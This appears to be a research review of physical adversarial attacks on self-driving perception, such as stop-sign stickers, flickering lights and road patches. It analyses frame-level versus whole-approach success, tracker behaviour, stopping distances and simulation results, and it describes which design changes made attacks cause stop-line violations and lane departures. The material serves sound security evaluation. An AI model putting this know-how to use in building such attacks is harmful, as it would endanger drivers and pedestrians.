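The rates fell by about one point on average. Seven of the nine fell, which might suggest a slight weakening, but at least seven would fall about 9% of the time if each were independently as likely to rise as to fall. The two large changes go in opposite directions.

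Each figure comes from few observations. At 30 frames per second, a 25 m drive at a steady 30 km/h gives about 90 frames, so a difference of 3 points is about three frames. Zhao and colleagues do not say how many times they drove each route. In the infrared test, the largest fall was from 96.3% to 84.5%, and one failed video out of ten would cause a fall almost as large. The researchers attribute the fluctuations to small differences in the car's path and to the hours between drives.

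Zhao and colleagues' two attacks provide a rough check on blur. If blur made the detector miss things in general, it would help the attack that hides a real sign and weaken the one that displays a false sign. On the straight road, however, hiding worked less well at the higher speed and the false sign worked much better. Strong blur is therefore unlikely to have influenced these results, though milder blur could have weakened the stickers while leaving the sign readable.

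The car may not have held the speeds listed in the table. Zhao and colleagues write that it "started moving from 25 m away". If it started from rest and accelerated steadily, it spent about 71% of the time in the first half of the distance and reached 30 km/h only near the sign. The faster drive would then contain a larger share of distant frames, and their hiding attack works better from far away. In separate recordings, its success rate averaged 89% between 20 and 25 m and 70% between 10 and 15 m. This 19-point difference is several times the one they measured between speeds, and it could have masked a small loss from speed.

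They also did not film a clean sign from the moving car. In separate recordings with the camera directly facing a clean stop sign, YOLO v3 detected it in every frame between 5 and 20 m and in 93% of frames between 20 and 25 m. Missed detections of a clean sign therefore probably explain little of the hiding rate on the straight road. The infrared researchers checked that the model still read the sign correctly with the light on and no pattern in front of it, but did not report clean-sign results for each speed.

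### A flickering light at 10, 20 and 30 km/h

Guo and colleagues lit a sign with a lamp that flickers too fast for people to notice. A rolling-shutter camera records the flicker as coloured stripes across the sign because it exposes each row of the image at a different moment. They drove a car past a stop sign at about 10, 20 and 30 km/h, filming with a camera of the type used in Baidu's Apollo driving platform. They found that neither the share of frames with the intended wrong label nor the consistency of the labels varied noticeably with speed. They chart the averages but do not say how many drives there were at each speed.

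Their clean control is better than most. The classifier read the unlit signs correctly in every video frame they tried, across various distances and lighting conditions. They also projected random stripes, which hardly ever caused an error. The wrong labels therefore came from the particular pattern, not from blur or stripes alone.

But the test contained almost no motion blur. Based on the camera's data, its focal length was about 4,000 pixels, and the researchers planned their road tests around an exposure of 1 millisecond. With those values, a sign 3 m to the side of a car moving at 30 km/h would blur by one pixel at a distance of 10 m, where the sign is about 300 pixels tall. The result is sound for slow daylight driving, but it can't show what happens when the blur is a tenth of the sign's height.

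Unlike a printed sign, the lamp in this attack also has to adjust to the car's position, and the researchers expect a very fast car to require shorter delays in their equipment. A longer exposure weakens the stripes even when the camera is still. In a one-tenth-scale laboratory model, the intended label never appeared at an exposure of 4 milliseconds, at any distance. If the attack failed at night on a fast road, the exposure alone might be the cause.

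The change in the car's position also affects the result. The group's light produced the intended label in 35% of frames when it was tuned for a single position of the car, and in about 83% when it adjusted to the car's position. Both drives were at around 10 km/h, so speed cannot account for the difference.

### Tests at a single speed

Two other groups recorded their speed but did not vary it. For *DARTS* (2018), Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues mounted a GoPro behind a windscreen and drove towards printed signs at 16 km/h, starting about 25 m away. They analysed every fifth frame, or about 34 frames per drive, and averaged the results of three drives for each sign. The system gave altered traffic signs the intended wrong label in 93% of the frames in which it detected a sign. The rate was 53% for altered company logos and similar images, and 97% for designs on blank discs.

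These percentages leave out every frame in which the detector found nothing. If blur had made a sign undetectable in half the frames, the success rate could still have been 93%. Repeating the test at a higher speed would therefore reveal little unless the researchers also reported the number of detections. They report no drives past a clean sign, although their classifiers classified all the clean, high-resolution pictures correctly.

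Jia and colleagues tested four attacks on YOLO v5 by driving at 20 to 30 km/h towards signs based on a 40 km/h speed limit, from 30 m away on a sunny day.

| Intended error | Frames | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sign missed | 824 | 96.5% |
| False speed-limit sign detected | 630 | 60.5% |
| Speed limit 40 read as any other sign | 525 | 90.5% |
| Speed limit 40 read as 60 | 645 | 92.9% |

At these speeds, one approach lasts 3.6 to 5.4 seconds, so each row probably combines several drives, but the paper does not state how many. Its formulas compare the altered sign with a clean one, except for the false sign, which has no original. The paper does not explain how frames were matched across drives.

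Factors other than speed also affected the attacks in their slower recordings. Raising the sign from 1.5 m to 5.5 m above the ground increased the success of the "60" attack from 3% to 57% at distances of 25 to 30 m, but lowered it by 45 percentage points within 10 m. At night, several attacks did worse at certain distances, which the researchers attribute to reflections. Because darkness brings both reflections and blur, a night test at a higher speed would have to separate their effects.

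### Has anyone separated speed from distance?

Speed itself partly weakens the attack. Zhao and colleagues, Guo and colleagues and the infrared researchers all varied the speed on the same route. As long as the car holds a steady speed, distance and angle can't explain a difference between the average success rates. But none of them reports success at each distance for each speed, so a loss confined to the last 10 m, where the formula predicts the most blur, could be missed in the averages. They also don't give results for a clean sign at each speed.

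Distance can weaken an attack even when speed plays no part. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports a test with photographs of signs printed on A4 paper, in which success clearly fell as the camera moved away but stayed similar from different angles. The prints were much smaller than real signs, so the distances do not carry over to a road.

The infrared researchers write that safety kept them from driving faster. A slower car can safely imitate some effects of speed, because blur depends on speed multiplied by exposure time. A car at 30 km/h with an exposure 3.8 times as long would produce the same forward-motion blur as a car at 70 mph. A dark filter on the lens could prevent overexposure, and keeping about every fourth frame would imitate the shorter approach time. The test would not reproduce the stronger vibration at high speed. With a clean sign next to the altered one, as in the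 ShapeShifter drives, it could measure the effect of blur at each distance.

### What highway speeds would add

A higher speed matters for a stop sign mainly because the car has to recognise it from further away. A car at 45 mph needs about 31 m to stop, even if it brakes without delay, and the drives described here began between 25 and 32 m from the sign. Almost all their measurements were therefore taken too close to the sign for that car to stop in time. At longer distances, the effect depends on the type of attack. Zhao and colleagues' hiding stickers worked best in their furthest distance band, whereas Jia and colleagues' false sign almost stopped working beyond 25 m. Going faster could therefore make a hidden stop sign more dangerous and a false one less so, even without motion blur.

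Highways have speed-limit signs instead of stop signs, and the last readings before the car passes one may count most because, as Guo and colleagues point out, newer readings may overwrite earlier ones. At 70 mph, the example camera would smear a sign 10 m away by 9 pixels with a 10-millisecond exposure and by 31 pixels, about 40% of the sign's height, with a 33-millisecond exposure. From the middle lane, the sign would be further to the side and would blur even more. If speed does weaken printed attacks directly, the effect is most likely to appear in these last frames at night, when the camera may also have trouble reading an ordinary sign.

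## When is a sign missed over a whole approach, and not only in some frames?

A car needs to recognise a stop sign only once, firmly enough to act on it, while it still has room to stop. If this never happens during an approach, the result is an approach-level miss. A per-frame success rate can't show whether a drive was a miss, because it leaves out where along the road the errors occurred.

### How late is too late?

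The last useful point depends on the car's speed, how hard it brakes and how long it takes to react:

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate) + speed × delay

The first term is the distance the car covers while braking, and the second is the distance it covers before the brakes take hold. Wang and colleagues take 3.4 m/s² as a safe braking rate and 6 m/s² as the maximum. The table below assumes gentler braking at 3 m/s² and a delay of half a second. The last column applies the RP2 drive-by protocol, starting at 76 m and sampling every tenth frame of a video at 30 frames per second.

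| Speed | Braking | Delay | Stopping distance | Sampled frames before that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 13.3 m | 4.5 m | 18 m | 20 of 26 |
| 30 mph | 30.0 m | 6.7 m | 37 m | 9 of 17 |
| 45 mph | 67.4 m | 10.1 m | 78 m | 0 of 11 |

The RP2 group's much shorter minimum distances correspond to braking at about 6.6 m/s² with no delay. With gentle braking, a car at 45 mph would overshoot slightly even if it recognised a clean sign in the first frame of the recording.

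How far a car stops past the line depends partly on how late it recognises the stop sign. *SoK* (2022), a review of attacks on driving software, uses three measures for stop signs. The stopping rate is the share of approaches in which the car stops, the violation rate is the share in which it crosses the stop line, and the violation distance is how far past the line it goes. A car at 20 mph that recognises the sign 15 m before the line stops 3 m beyond it, or at the line if it brakes harder, at 3.8 m/s². If it recognises the sign only at 5 feet, as the RP2 classifiers did, it stops about 16 m beyond the line.

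### Both sides counted on a vote

Lu and colleagues (July 2017) and Eykholt and colleagues both assumed that a car would take a majority vote over several frames before acting. Lu's group thought the vote would protect the car. Attacks seemed weaker from far away, so they expected the detector to be mostly correct in the first frames where it could find a sign at all.

The RP2 group took the same rule to mean that a successful alteration has to work over a wide range of distances and angles, as the group's stickers had. Although the two groups agreed about how a car would decide, they disagreed about how many frames an attack could succeed in.

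The Illinois group described a rolling vote over the last few frames. With a window of five, the software would accept the sign as soon as it recognized it in three of them. The RP2 group wrote of "simple majority voting" without giving a window. A car cannot use a vote over the whole approach, because the count is complete only once the car has passed the sign. A rolling vote can succeed even if most frames in a drive are wrong, provided a few correct ones come close together.

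The car also keeps moving during a rolling vote. At 20 mph, with every tenth frame used, it travels 6 m between the first and third of three consecutive correct frames. To start braking 18 m from the sign, it needs the first of those frames at least 24 m from the sign.

### Twenty-six frames, 85% of them wrong

If a drive at 20 mph has 26 sampled frames, and the model gets each one wrong with an independent probability of 0.85, it gets all 26 wrong with a probability of 0.85²⁶, or about 1.5%. That is the share of missed approaches if one correct frame is enough to count the sign as recognized. The share is much higher if more correct frames are required.

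| What the system needs before it accepts the sign | Approaches in which it never does |
|---|---|
| One correct frame | 1.5% |
| Three correct frames anywhere | 23% |
| Two correct frames in a row | 60% |
| Three correct frames among the last five | 76% |
| Correct frames in a majority of all 26 | over 99.99% |

The per-frame success rate is 85% in every row. If one correct frame is enough but has to come before the car is 18 m from the sign, only the first 20 frames count, and the chance of missing the sign rises from 1.5% to 3.9%. At 30 mph, with nine frames before the 37 m mark, the chance is 23%.

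All these figures assume that errors in different frames are independent, which is badly wrong for a video. Errors come in runs, because a model that misreads the sign at 40 m will most likely misread it again in the next frame, at 39.7 m. If errors were independent, a system that checked all 256 frames instead of every tenth would miss fewer than one approach in a quintillion. In the RP2 drives, the correct labels seem to have come only in the last 5 feet, after 28 wrong ones. Independent errors at a rate of 85% would produce 28 in a row only about 1% of the time.

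Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, allow for such runs in their statistics. They worked in the CARLA simulator with three driving models that take camera pictures and answer in words. A car approached a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h, past a bus shelter with an adversarial patch on it, and the researchers took a frame every half second, or 8 to 12 per trial. Their significance tests treat the frames of one trial as correlated. A standard formula gives an idea of how much this matters:

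effective number of frames = total frames ÷ (1 + (frames per trial − 1) × correlation)

With five trials of ten frames each and a correlation of 0.5, the 50 frames are worth about nine independent ones.

Patches designed for one model led another to recommend the intended unsafe action in 65% to 79% of frames. Fernandez and colleagues argue that errors this persistent can overwhelm software that filters out brief mistakes, but they infer this from the share of frames, which is not enough to support it. At 30 km/h, a car braking at 3 m/s² after half a second needs about 16 m to stop. If the patch comes into view at 30 m, the outcome depends on the roughly four frames per trial recorded while the car can still stop in time, and the overall percentage does not show how many of those were wrong. The paper also reports "scenario-level" success rates, such as 76.0%, but these can't be shares of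 whole approaches either, because with five trials per scenario those would be multiples of 20%.

### The dark sign against the trees

The drives by Lu and colleagues (December 2017) show misses clustering in real data. In one recording, the darker print of their third, most heavily altered sign stands in front of trees. Faster R-CNN missed it in 30 of 42 frames, a per-frame success rate of 71% for the attack, and found the clean sign nearby in all 42. It found the altered sign in none of the 17 far frames, 4 of the 14 at medium distance and 8 of the 11 near ones. If the 12 detections had been spread at random over the 42 frames, the chance that none would fall in the far frames is about 1 in 2,100.

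If the frames in this recording come from a single drive, whether and when the car recognises the sign depends on the acceptance rule. If one correct frame is enough, the car recognises the sign at medium distance. If at least three of five consecutive frames must be correct, it recognises the sign by the near band, and may do so earlier if the four correct frames at medium distance were close together. If a majority of all 42 frames must be correct, it never recognises the sign.

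Whether the car could stop depends on where the bands lie, and the group gives no distances. If the frames were evenly spaced over a drive from 76 m, the medium band would run from about 45 m to 20 m from the sign. A car that acts on one detection could then stop in time at 20 mph. At 30 mph it would have to recognise the sign by 37 m, so it could stop only if one of the four detections in the medium band came between about 45 and 37 m. If the drive began at 40 m instead, the medium band would run from about 24 m to 10 m, and even at 20 mph the car could stop only if one of the four detections came between 24 and 18 m.

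Other recordings from the same test have different orders.

| Sign and background | Found far away | Found at medium distance | Found near | Frames missed | Clean sign found (far, medium, near) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, dark print, trees | 0 of 17 | 4 of 14 | 8 of 11 | 71% | 17 of 17, 14 of 14, 11 of 11 |
| Second, dark print, trees | 4 of 17 | 6 of 11 | 0 of 14 | 76% | no count |
| Third, light print, sky | 0 of 28 | 0 of 13 | 22 of 24 | 66% | 0 of 24, 2 of 13, 18 of 24 |
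| Third, dark print, sky | 14 of 27 | 3 of 13 | 26 of 27 | 36% | 20 of 27, 13 of 13, 27 of 27 |

The 71% sign is more dangerous than the second sign, even though the second has the highest percentage of misses among the four. Faster R-CNN missed the 71% sign at the start of the approach. It detected the second sign in 10 of the first 28 frames and lost it only at close range, when a car that had acted on those detections would already be braking.

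The results for the light print against the sky followed a similar order, with the detector missing the sign in every far and medium frame. It found the clean sign just as late, so there is no evidence that the pattern delayed recognition, although the clean sign was smaller and so harder to find. In the last recording, the detector found the sign, missed it in most medium-distance frames, and then found it again. The car's response in that case depends on how long its tracker, the software that links detections across frames, keeps a sign after the detector loses it.

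The 71% success rate that Wang and colleagues measured for RP2 stickers against YOLO v2 also depends on which distances are counted. For each attack, they define a critical range that begins where the detector starts to find a clean sign and ends at the minimum braking distance, after which a detection comes too late to help. Within this range the success rate is 33.1%, which matches the average over their three distance bands from 5 to 20 m. In those bands, YOLO v2 missed the clean sign in an average of 32.5% of frames, so the stickers made almost no difference there.

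### Longest runs and first recognition

The longest run of missed frames is one alternative to a percentage. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* reports a run of 69 frames, or 2.3 seconds, in which YOLO v4-tiny did not detect a pedestrian wearing the new patch. The runs for three earlier designs were 12, 5 and 9 frames in the same kind of drive. A run of 69 is only 22% of the about 309 frames in a 20 m approach at 7 km/h, but it is still a serious failure because it came in roughly the last 4 m before the car reached the person.

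Judging safety from a run of missed frames requires its location and its length in metres. At 7 km/h, a car travels 4.5 m in 2.3 seconds and needs only 1.6 m to stop, so the detector missed the person over the whole stopping distance. At 20 mph, a car covers 4.5 m in half a second. If the patch worked only over those last 4.5 m, the car would have had to start stopping about 13 m earlier, where the detector could still detect the person.

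*SoK* includes a related measure, the best attack success rate in any *n* consecutive frames, which it credits to Zhao and colleagues. A tester slides a window of *n* frames along the video and reports the stretch with the most misses. The dark sign against the trees scores 100% for every window of up to 17 frames, but so does any clean sign that stays out of the detector's range for 17 frames.

The distance of first stable recognition, where the system first meets its own acceptance rule, such as three detections in five frames, is more useful. A reader can compare it directly with the stopping distance. Wang and colleagues do not report it, but their detection rates allow an estimate for a sign they made by the method of Jia and colleagues and tested on YOLO v5. The average success rate was 41% over distances from 4 to 45 m. The detector found the clean sign in 52% of frames between 30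 and 35 m, and the altered sign in a similar share, 48%, between 25 and 30 m. So the alteration delayed recognition by about 5 m, or 0.4 seconds at 30 mph. That delay could matter if the car brakes gently but may hardly matter if it brakes hard. A reader can judge this much more easily from the 5 m delay than from the 41% success rate.

### What moves the percentage

Consider a drive at constant speed in which the system misses the sign up to one point and recognises it from then on. The percentage then follows from three distances:

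per-frame success rate = (start − recognition) ÷ (start − end)

If a car first recognises a sign at 15 m, it does so 3 m too late to brake gently from 20 mph. The attack's per-frame success rate on this same approach depends on where the recording starts and stops. The rate is 80% if the recording runs from 76 m until the car passes the sign, 63% if it starts at 40 m, and 40% if it starts at 25 m. Starting at 76 m but stopping at 10 m raises the rate to 92%.

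The effect is just as large in real measurements. The 41% for YOLO v5 falls to 12% if the average starts at 30 m, and to 2% if it starts at 20 m.

The confidence threshold changes the percentage of frames in which a sign is missed, and can also change whether the car detects the sign in time to stop. Suppose a detector's confidence in an altered sign rises steadily from 0 at 76 m to 1 at the sign. With a threshold of 0.3, it first reports the sign at 53 m and misses it in 30% of frames, while with a threshold of 0.8, it first reports the sign at 15 m and misses it in 80%. A car at 20 mph could stop comfortably only in the first case. If a test reports the confidence for each frame, readers can apply their own system's threshold.

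Testers also have to decide how closely a detector's box must fit an object. The usual rule counts the object as missed unless the detector's box and the object's true box share at least half of the total area they cover. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* argues that a car would still brake for a person whom the detector has only half boxed. Its stricter measure counts a miss only if no box touches the person. In digital tests of an earlier patch on YOLO v3, the attack's success rate was 52% under the usual rule and 36% under the stricter one, even though the stricter one counts a picture as a success if the detector misses anyone in it.

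If errors come in long runs, sampling every fifteenth frame instead of every tenth barely changes the percentage of frames in which the sign is missed, as the RP2 group found. But it gives the system fewer chances to recognise the sign. In the example with independent frames, it would leave 17 frames instead of 26 and raise the share of missed approaches from 1.5% to 6%. It also delays recognition under any rule that requires several frames. Two groups can therefore report the same percentage for systems that would recognise the sign at quite different distances.

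### What a test has to record

To tell whether a sign is missed over a whole approach, testers need to record the time, the car's speed, its distance from the stop line and the detector's confidence for every frame. They also have to state the acceptance rule, the braking rate and the delay. At 45 mph, the car travels 13 m during a rolling vote that needs three frames sampled ten frames apart, and it needs another 78 m to stop, so recording would have to begin at least 91 m from the line. Testers need the same figures for a clean sign.

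*RACF* (2026), a proposal for making a car's distance estimates more reliable, comes close to such a record. The researchers logged detections, confidence, estimated distance to the sign, brake commands and times for each frame. They also counted the vehicle's correct stops and measured how late it braked, in ten two-stop trials per setting. However, they added the patch only after the detector had found the sign steadily, and kept it there for half a second to three seconds. The trials therefore test whether a car loses a sign it has already found, not whether it fails to find the sign in time.

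*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates both by frame and over whole approaches. It studies the reverse error, in which a car stops for a poster that people do not take for a stop sign. In digital tests on eight detectors, three existing designs had average success rates of 15%, 17% and 46%, and the paper's new design had 83%. In ten simulated approaches per design, the car stopped every time for the new poster and never for the other three.

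Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to how far away the detector first recognizes the poster as a stop sign. One of the older posters fooled YOLO v3, the detector it was designed for, in 98.6% of the digital tests. On a real road, the same detector mistook it for a stop sign only once it was about 15 m away, compared with 30 m for the new poster, and in the simulation the older one took effect too late to make the car stop. Distance may not be the whole explanation, because the older poster worked in at most about 20% of tests on the other seven detectors. If the simulated car used one of those, the poster may have failed to fool it.

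Ten approaches per sign is also a small sample. If a car stops correctly on all ten, its true rate of missing the sign over a whole approach could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 approaches without a miss, and extra frames from the same ten drives don't count as additional approaches.

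## Do missed frames make a driving system break a traffic rule?

A driving system goes through several steps between detecting a stop sign in a frame and braking. The detector passes its boxes to a tracker, which gives the planner a list of objects. The planner decides to stop, and a controller applies the brakes. Each step can reduce the effect of the detector's errors or make them worse. In one set of simulated drives, published stop-sign attacks fooled the detectors in about 45% of frames on average but never made the car run the sign. After a redesign, similar attacks made the car run the sign in about 70% of drives.

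### How a tracker remembers a sign

*Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual tracker design. (Wei Jia, lead author of the 2022 tests of altered speed-limit signs on YOLO v5, belongs to a different group.) The tracker keeps a record of each object's position and speed, called a track. It predicts where each object will appear in the next frame, matches the detector's new boxes to these predictions by how much they overlap, and corrects each track with its matching box.

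The tracker creates a track only after the detector has found an object in H frames in a row, which filters out false detections. It deletes the track after R frames in a row without a match, so a shorter gap doesn't end the track. One recommended setting is a fifth of a second for H and two seconds for R, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second. With that setting, a car at 20 mph travels 18 m after the last detection before the tracker deletes the sign's track.

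Working driving software can drop a sign much sooner. Wang and colleagues took an H of 4 and an R of 6 from Baidu's Apollo, and an H of 3 and an R of 5 from Autoware, another driving system. At 20 frames per second, Apollo's R of 6 would drop a sign after 0.3 seconds, or 2.7 m of travel at 20 mph.

### Does an attack have to succeed in 98% of frames?

Jia and colleagues (2020) reasoned that an attack that only hides an object must fool the detector for R frames in a row. If R is 60, one detection every 60 frames is enough to keep the object tracked, so they put the necessary success rate above 59/60, or 98.3%. They wrote that no existing attack came close to that rate, although the ShapeShifter signs arguably had, at 99.9%.

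The 98% figure depends on R. With Apollo's R of 6, the same reasoning gives 5/6, or 83%. Even with an R of 60, a much lower rate can be enough if the misses are consecutive. In an approach of 256 frames, 60 misses in a row delete the track, although they are only 23% of the frames.

The calculation also assumes that the tracker already has a track for the object, but a car approaching a stop sign starts without one. Suppose the detector misses an altered sign in 85% of frames, independently. The chance of six detections in a row somewhere in 256 frames is about 0.2%, so the tracker would almost never create a track, even though 85% is far below 98%. If a track already existed, the tracker would almost never delete it at the same miss rate. Real errors come in runs, so these exact figures don't apply to a road, but preventing a track is still much easier than getting an existing one deleted.

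### Three frames aimed at the tracker

Jia and colleagues (2020) also exploited the tracker's matching. Their attack hides an object's real box and makes the detector report a similar box slightly to one side. The tracker adds this box to the object's existing track and calculates that the object is moving sideways. When the detector recovers, the real box may be too far from the predicted position to match. The false track can last another R frames, while the real object has no track for H frames.

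The test used 20 clips from a public collection of driving videos. In ten, the aim was to make a parked car seem to move into the lane, and in the other ten, to make a car ahead seem to leave it. On average, fooling two or three frames in a row was enough. With three, nearly every attempt succeeded, compared with at most about 25% for an attack that only hid the car.

The group counted an attack as successful if the car's bounding box no longer matched any existing track when the attack ended. They didn't test whether a vehicle would brake or crash. They also used software to alter each recorded frame separately, whereas a printed patch shows the same pattern throughout.

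None of the clips tested a stop sign, but the rule about R consecutive misses applies to any tracked object. The three-frame result is less worrying for a stop sign than for a car. With an H of 6, the tracker would create a new track for the sign after a fifth of a second, in which a car at 20 mph covers 1.8 m. That delay could matter just before the last braking point, but it would not hide the sign for a whole approach.

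### Five stop-sign tests without a violation

Wang and colleagues tested how a complete driving system responds to the detections from altered stop signs. They reran three published methods against four detectors. The original researchers could not supply code, so Wang's team rebuilt two of the methods and, for the third, printed sign images that Zhao's group had shared. The rebuilt RP2 signs fooled YOLO v2 in 61.0% of frames within 30 feet outdoors, close to the original 63.5%.

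The group then put the detection rates from its road videos into SVL, a driving simulator. If a detector had missed the sign in 60% of frames at a given distance, for example, software randomly discarded 60% of the simulated detections at that distance. The remaining detections went to a tracker, Apollo's planner and a speed controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The group reports how often the car crossed the stop line in ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

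| Method | Detector | Average per-frame success rate | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 0% |
| Wei Jia's group | YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 0% |
| Wei Jia's group | YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

The attacks mostly hid the sign while the car was still far enough away to stop. From 30 mph, the simulated car could stop in about 15 m. YOLO v3 detected Zhao's sign in only 38% of frames between 20 and 25 m, but in 90% between 15 and 20 m, so the tracker was tracking the sign before the car reached its last braking point.

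The zero for RP2, the attack with the highest per-frame rate, is weaker evidence than it looks because it may rest on ten runs at 25 mph. In a later comparison, the group included only speeds at which the car always stopped for a clean sign, and it left out RP2 at 30 and 35 mph. YOLO v2 never found a clean sign beyond 20 m, and the car needed about 20 m to stop from 35 mph, so the car probably failed to stop for clean signs too.

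### What changed after the redesign

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the signs to account for the car's whole approach to the sign. Earlier researchers had weighted every sign size equally within a range they chose without considering the car. Wang's team gave more weight to the small sizes that appear in most frames, and concentrated on the critical range, where a detection can still make the car stop in time.

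| Sign and detector | Success over all distances | Success in the critical range | Violations at 25 mph | At 30 mph | At 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2, original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% | – | – |
| RP2, YOLO v2, redesigned | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% | – | – |
| Wei Jia's method, YOLO v3, original | 53.3% | 33.8% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Wei Jia's method, YOLO v3, redesigned | 70.4% | 65.6% | 40% | 100% | – |
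| Wei Jia's method, YOLO v5, original | 41.0% | 26.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wei Jia's method, YOLO v5, redesigned | 62.3% | 57.4% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

(The 10% comes from a further modified version of the sign.)

Correcting only the sizes raised the violation rate to 20% on average, and correcting only the range raised it to about 28%. Correcting both raised it to about 70%.

The original RP2 sign fooled its detector in 71% of frames, compared with 62% for the redesigned YOLO v5 sign. But the car stopped for the RP2 sign in all ten runs at 25 mph, and ran the YOLO v5 sign in eight of ten runs at 30 mph and all ten at 35 mph. The detectors and speeds differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, the sign that caused violations had the higher success rate in the critical range, despite its lower overall rate. The redesigned signs also caused violations when their overall success rates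 were well below 98%, probably because they kept the tracker from creating a track in time.

How hard the car brakes also matters. Wang and colleagues repeated the YOLO v5 test at 35 mph with three tracker settings and two braking rates. At 6 m/s², the original sign never caused a violation. At 3.4 m/s², it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker setting and 50% with Autoware's. The stated average implies 40% for the third setting, a tracker with a two-second memory at 20 frames per second. Ten runs per setting are too few to rank the trackers, but the claim that existing attacks have no effect on driving evidently depends on hard braking. Some of these violations might also have happened with a clean sign, because the car needs 36 m to stop at the gentler rate and YOLO v5 found a clean sign in only a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 m. The group gives no clean-sign result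 for comparison. The redesigned sign caused violations in 90% to 100% of runs under every setting.

The claim doesn't extend to pedestrians either. When the pedestrian wore an existing adversarial T-shirt, the simulated car hit them in 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. With a shirt redesigned for driving, the rate was 82%. The group gives no collision rate for an ordinary shirt.

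### Why slow cars ran one sign and fast cars another

In 2022, *SoK* counted 63 attacks and defences for driving systems, of which only 16 (25.4%) came with a test of the whole system. For camera object detection, the most studied part, the share was 7.4%. Almost all comparable attack research on drones and speech recognition included such tests. One obstacle is that a suitable research car could cost $250,000.

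The same researchers reran ShapeShifter, RP2 and Zhao's method in simulation at 10 to 30 mph, in 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. Only the ShapeShifter sign caused any violations, and only at 10 mph. The detector missed it in over 90% of frames within 10 m, but the tracker was already tracking the sign by then and kept it. At constant speed, a car covers 10 m in 2.2 seconds at 10 mph and 1.5 seconds at 15 mph. A tracker that keeps an undetected sign for two seconds would therefore drop it before the car arrived only at 10 mph. This estimate is rough because a braking car takes longer, but it fits the result.

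Wang's redesigned signs were more dangerous at higher speeds. They worked from further away and could keep the tracker from creating a track before the car reached the last point where it could brake in time, which is further from the sign when the car is moving fast. A sign that fools the detector only at close range has to keep fooling it until the tracker drops an existing track, and a slow approach gives it more time.

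### Road patches and lane keeping

A car can stop correctly after recognising a sign once, but it has to locate its lane continuously. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) studied automated lane centering, in which a network finds the lane lines in each camera frame and a controller steers towards the middle of the lane. The attack uses a road patch whose dirt-like pattern makes the detected lane bend to one side.

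One fooled frame has almost no effect. The controller can change the steering angle by at most 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds, or 1.25 degrees before the next camera frame. At 45 mph, this moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 mm. The effect grows quickly if the errors continue in the same direction. The steering angle then grows in proportion to time, the car's heading with the square of time, and its sideways shift with the cube:

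sideways shift ≈ 0.3 mm × (number of consecutive fooled frames)³

By this rough estimate, the car moves 0.8 m sideways in 14 frames, or 0.7 seconds. Sato and colleagues calculate that a typical car leaves its highway lane after moving 0.735 m sideways. In 80 scenarios based on recorded drives, their attack succeeded at least 97.5% of the time, after 0.9 seconds or less on average. They assume that a driver needs 2.5 seconds to react.

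As the car drifts, the camera sees the patch from new positions, so the patch's design has to account for this movement. With a 12 m patch, a comparison attack that ignored the car's response never succeeded, while the full method succeeded in 66% of scenarios. With a 36 m patch, the rates were 50% and 100%.

In a closed-loop simulation with an adversarial patch, a car running OpenPilot hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run, from 18 starting positions on each of two roads. The patch was 5.4 m wide and 70 m long, far too large for a sign.

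The researchers also drove a Toyota Camry with OpenPilot at about 28 mph in a lane with cardboard boxes beside it. They fed the false lane lines from the simulation into the software instead of putting a patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten trials with the false lines and in none of the ten without them. The collision warning sounded in five trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the researchers never saw the automatic emergency brake engage.

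The Camry trials are good evidence that false lane lines can steer a real car into an obstacle, but they didn't test whether a full-size printed patch would produce those lines. The group tested a printed patch separately, on a one-twelfth-scale paper road with a stationary camera. OpenPilot's steering angle was 24.5 degrees to the left with the patch and 0.9 degrees to the right without it.

### How far to trust the simulations

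*SoK* checked its simulator by comparing detections of a ShapeShifter sign in 20 real drives with detections in a similar simulated scene. The average correlation was 0.75, which *SoK* describes as strong. That still leaves almost half the variation unexplained, and the correlation would be just as high if the simulator overstated every detection rate by the same amount. The comparison also covers only the detector's output, so it doesn't show whether a real car would have stopped.

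Wang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using detection rates from a real road. But discarding detections at random breaks up the runs of misses and hits that occur in real video. Scattered misses rarely delete a track, so the method may understate the danger from a sign that is already being tracked. It may also overstate the danger from a sign that the detector finds in one unbroken run of frames, because scattered hits rarely create a track. Replaying the recorded detections in order would preserve these runs.

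The attackers in these tests also had full knowledge of the detector, and Wang's group collected its road videos only on sunny days. A real car could use a map of stop signs to stop even if its camera missed one, and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, might detect a pedestrian the camera misses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on real driving systems remains unclear.

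Qi Alfred Chen of the University of California, Irvine, is an author of all four main papers here, so their agreement that whole-system tests are important is not independent confirmation.

### Driving systems without a separate tracker

An end-to-end driving model uses a single network to turn camera images into a planned path. It doesn't necessarily have a tracker with fixed values of H and R, so the results for stop signs don't directly apply to it. The model might ignore a brief error or swerve because of it.

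Sahu and colleagues say such models need more than open-loop tests, in which researchers feed a model recorded drives and compare its planned path with an expert's. They instead compare closed-loop driving with and without an attack. Other recent tests are less like driving toward a sign or patch. *PhysPatch* (2025), a study of patches against models that combine vision and language, uses only the first frame of each of 1,000 driving scenes.

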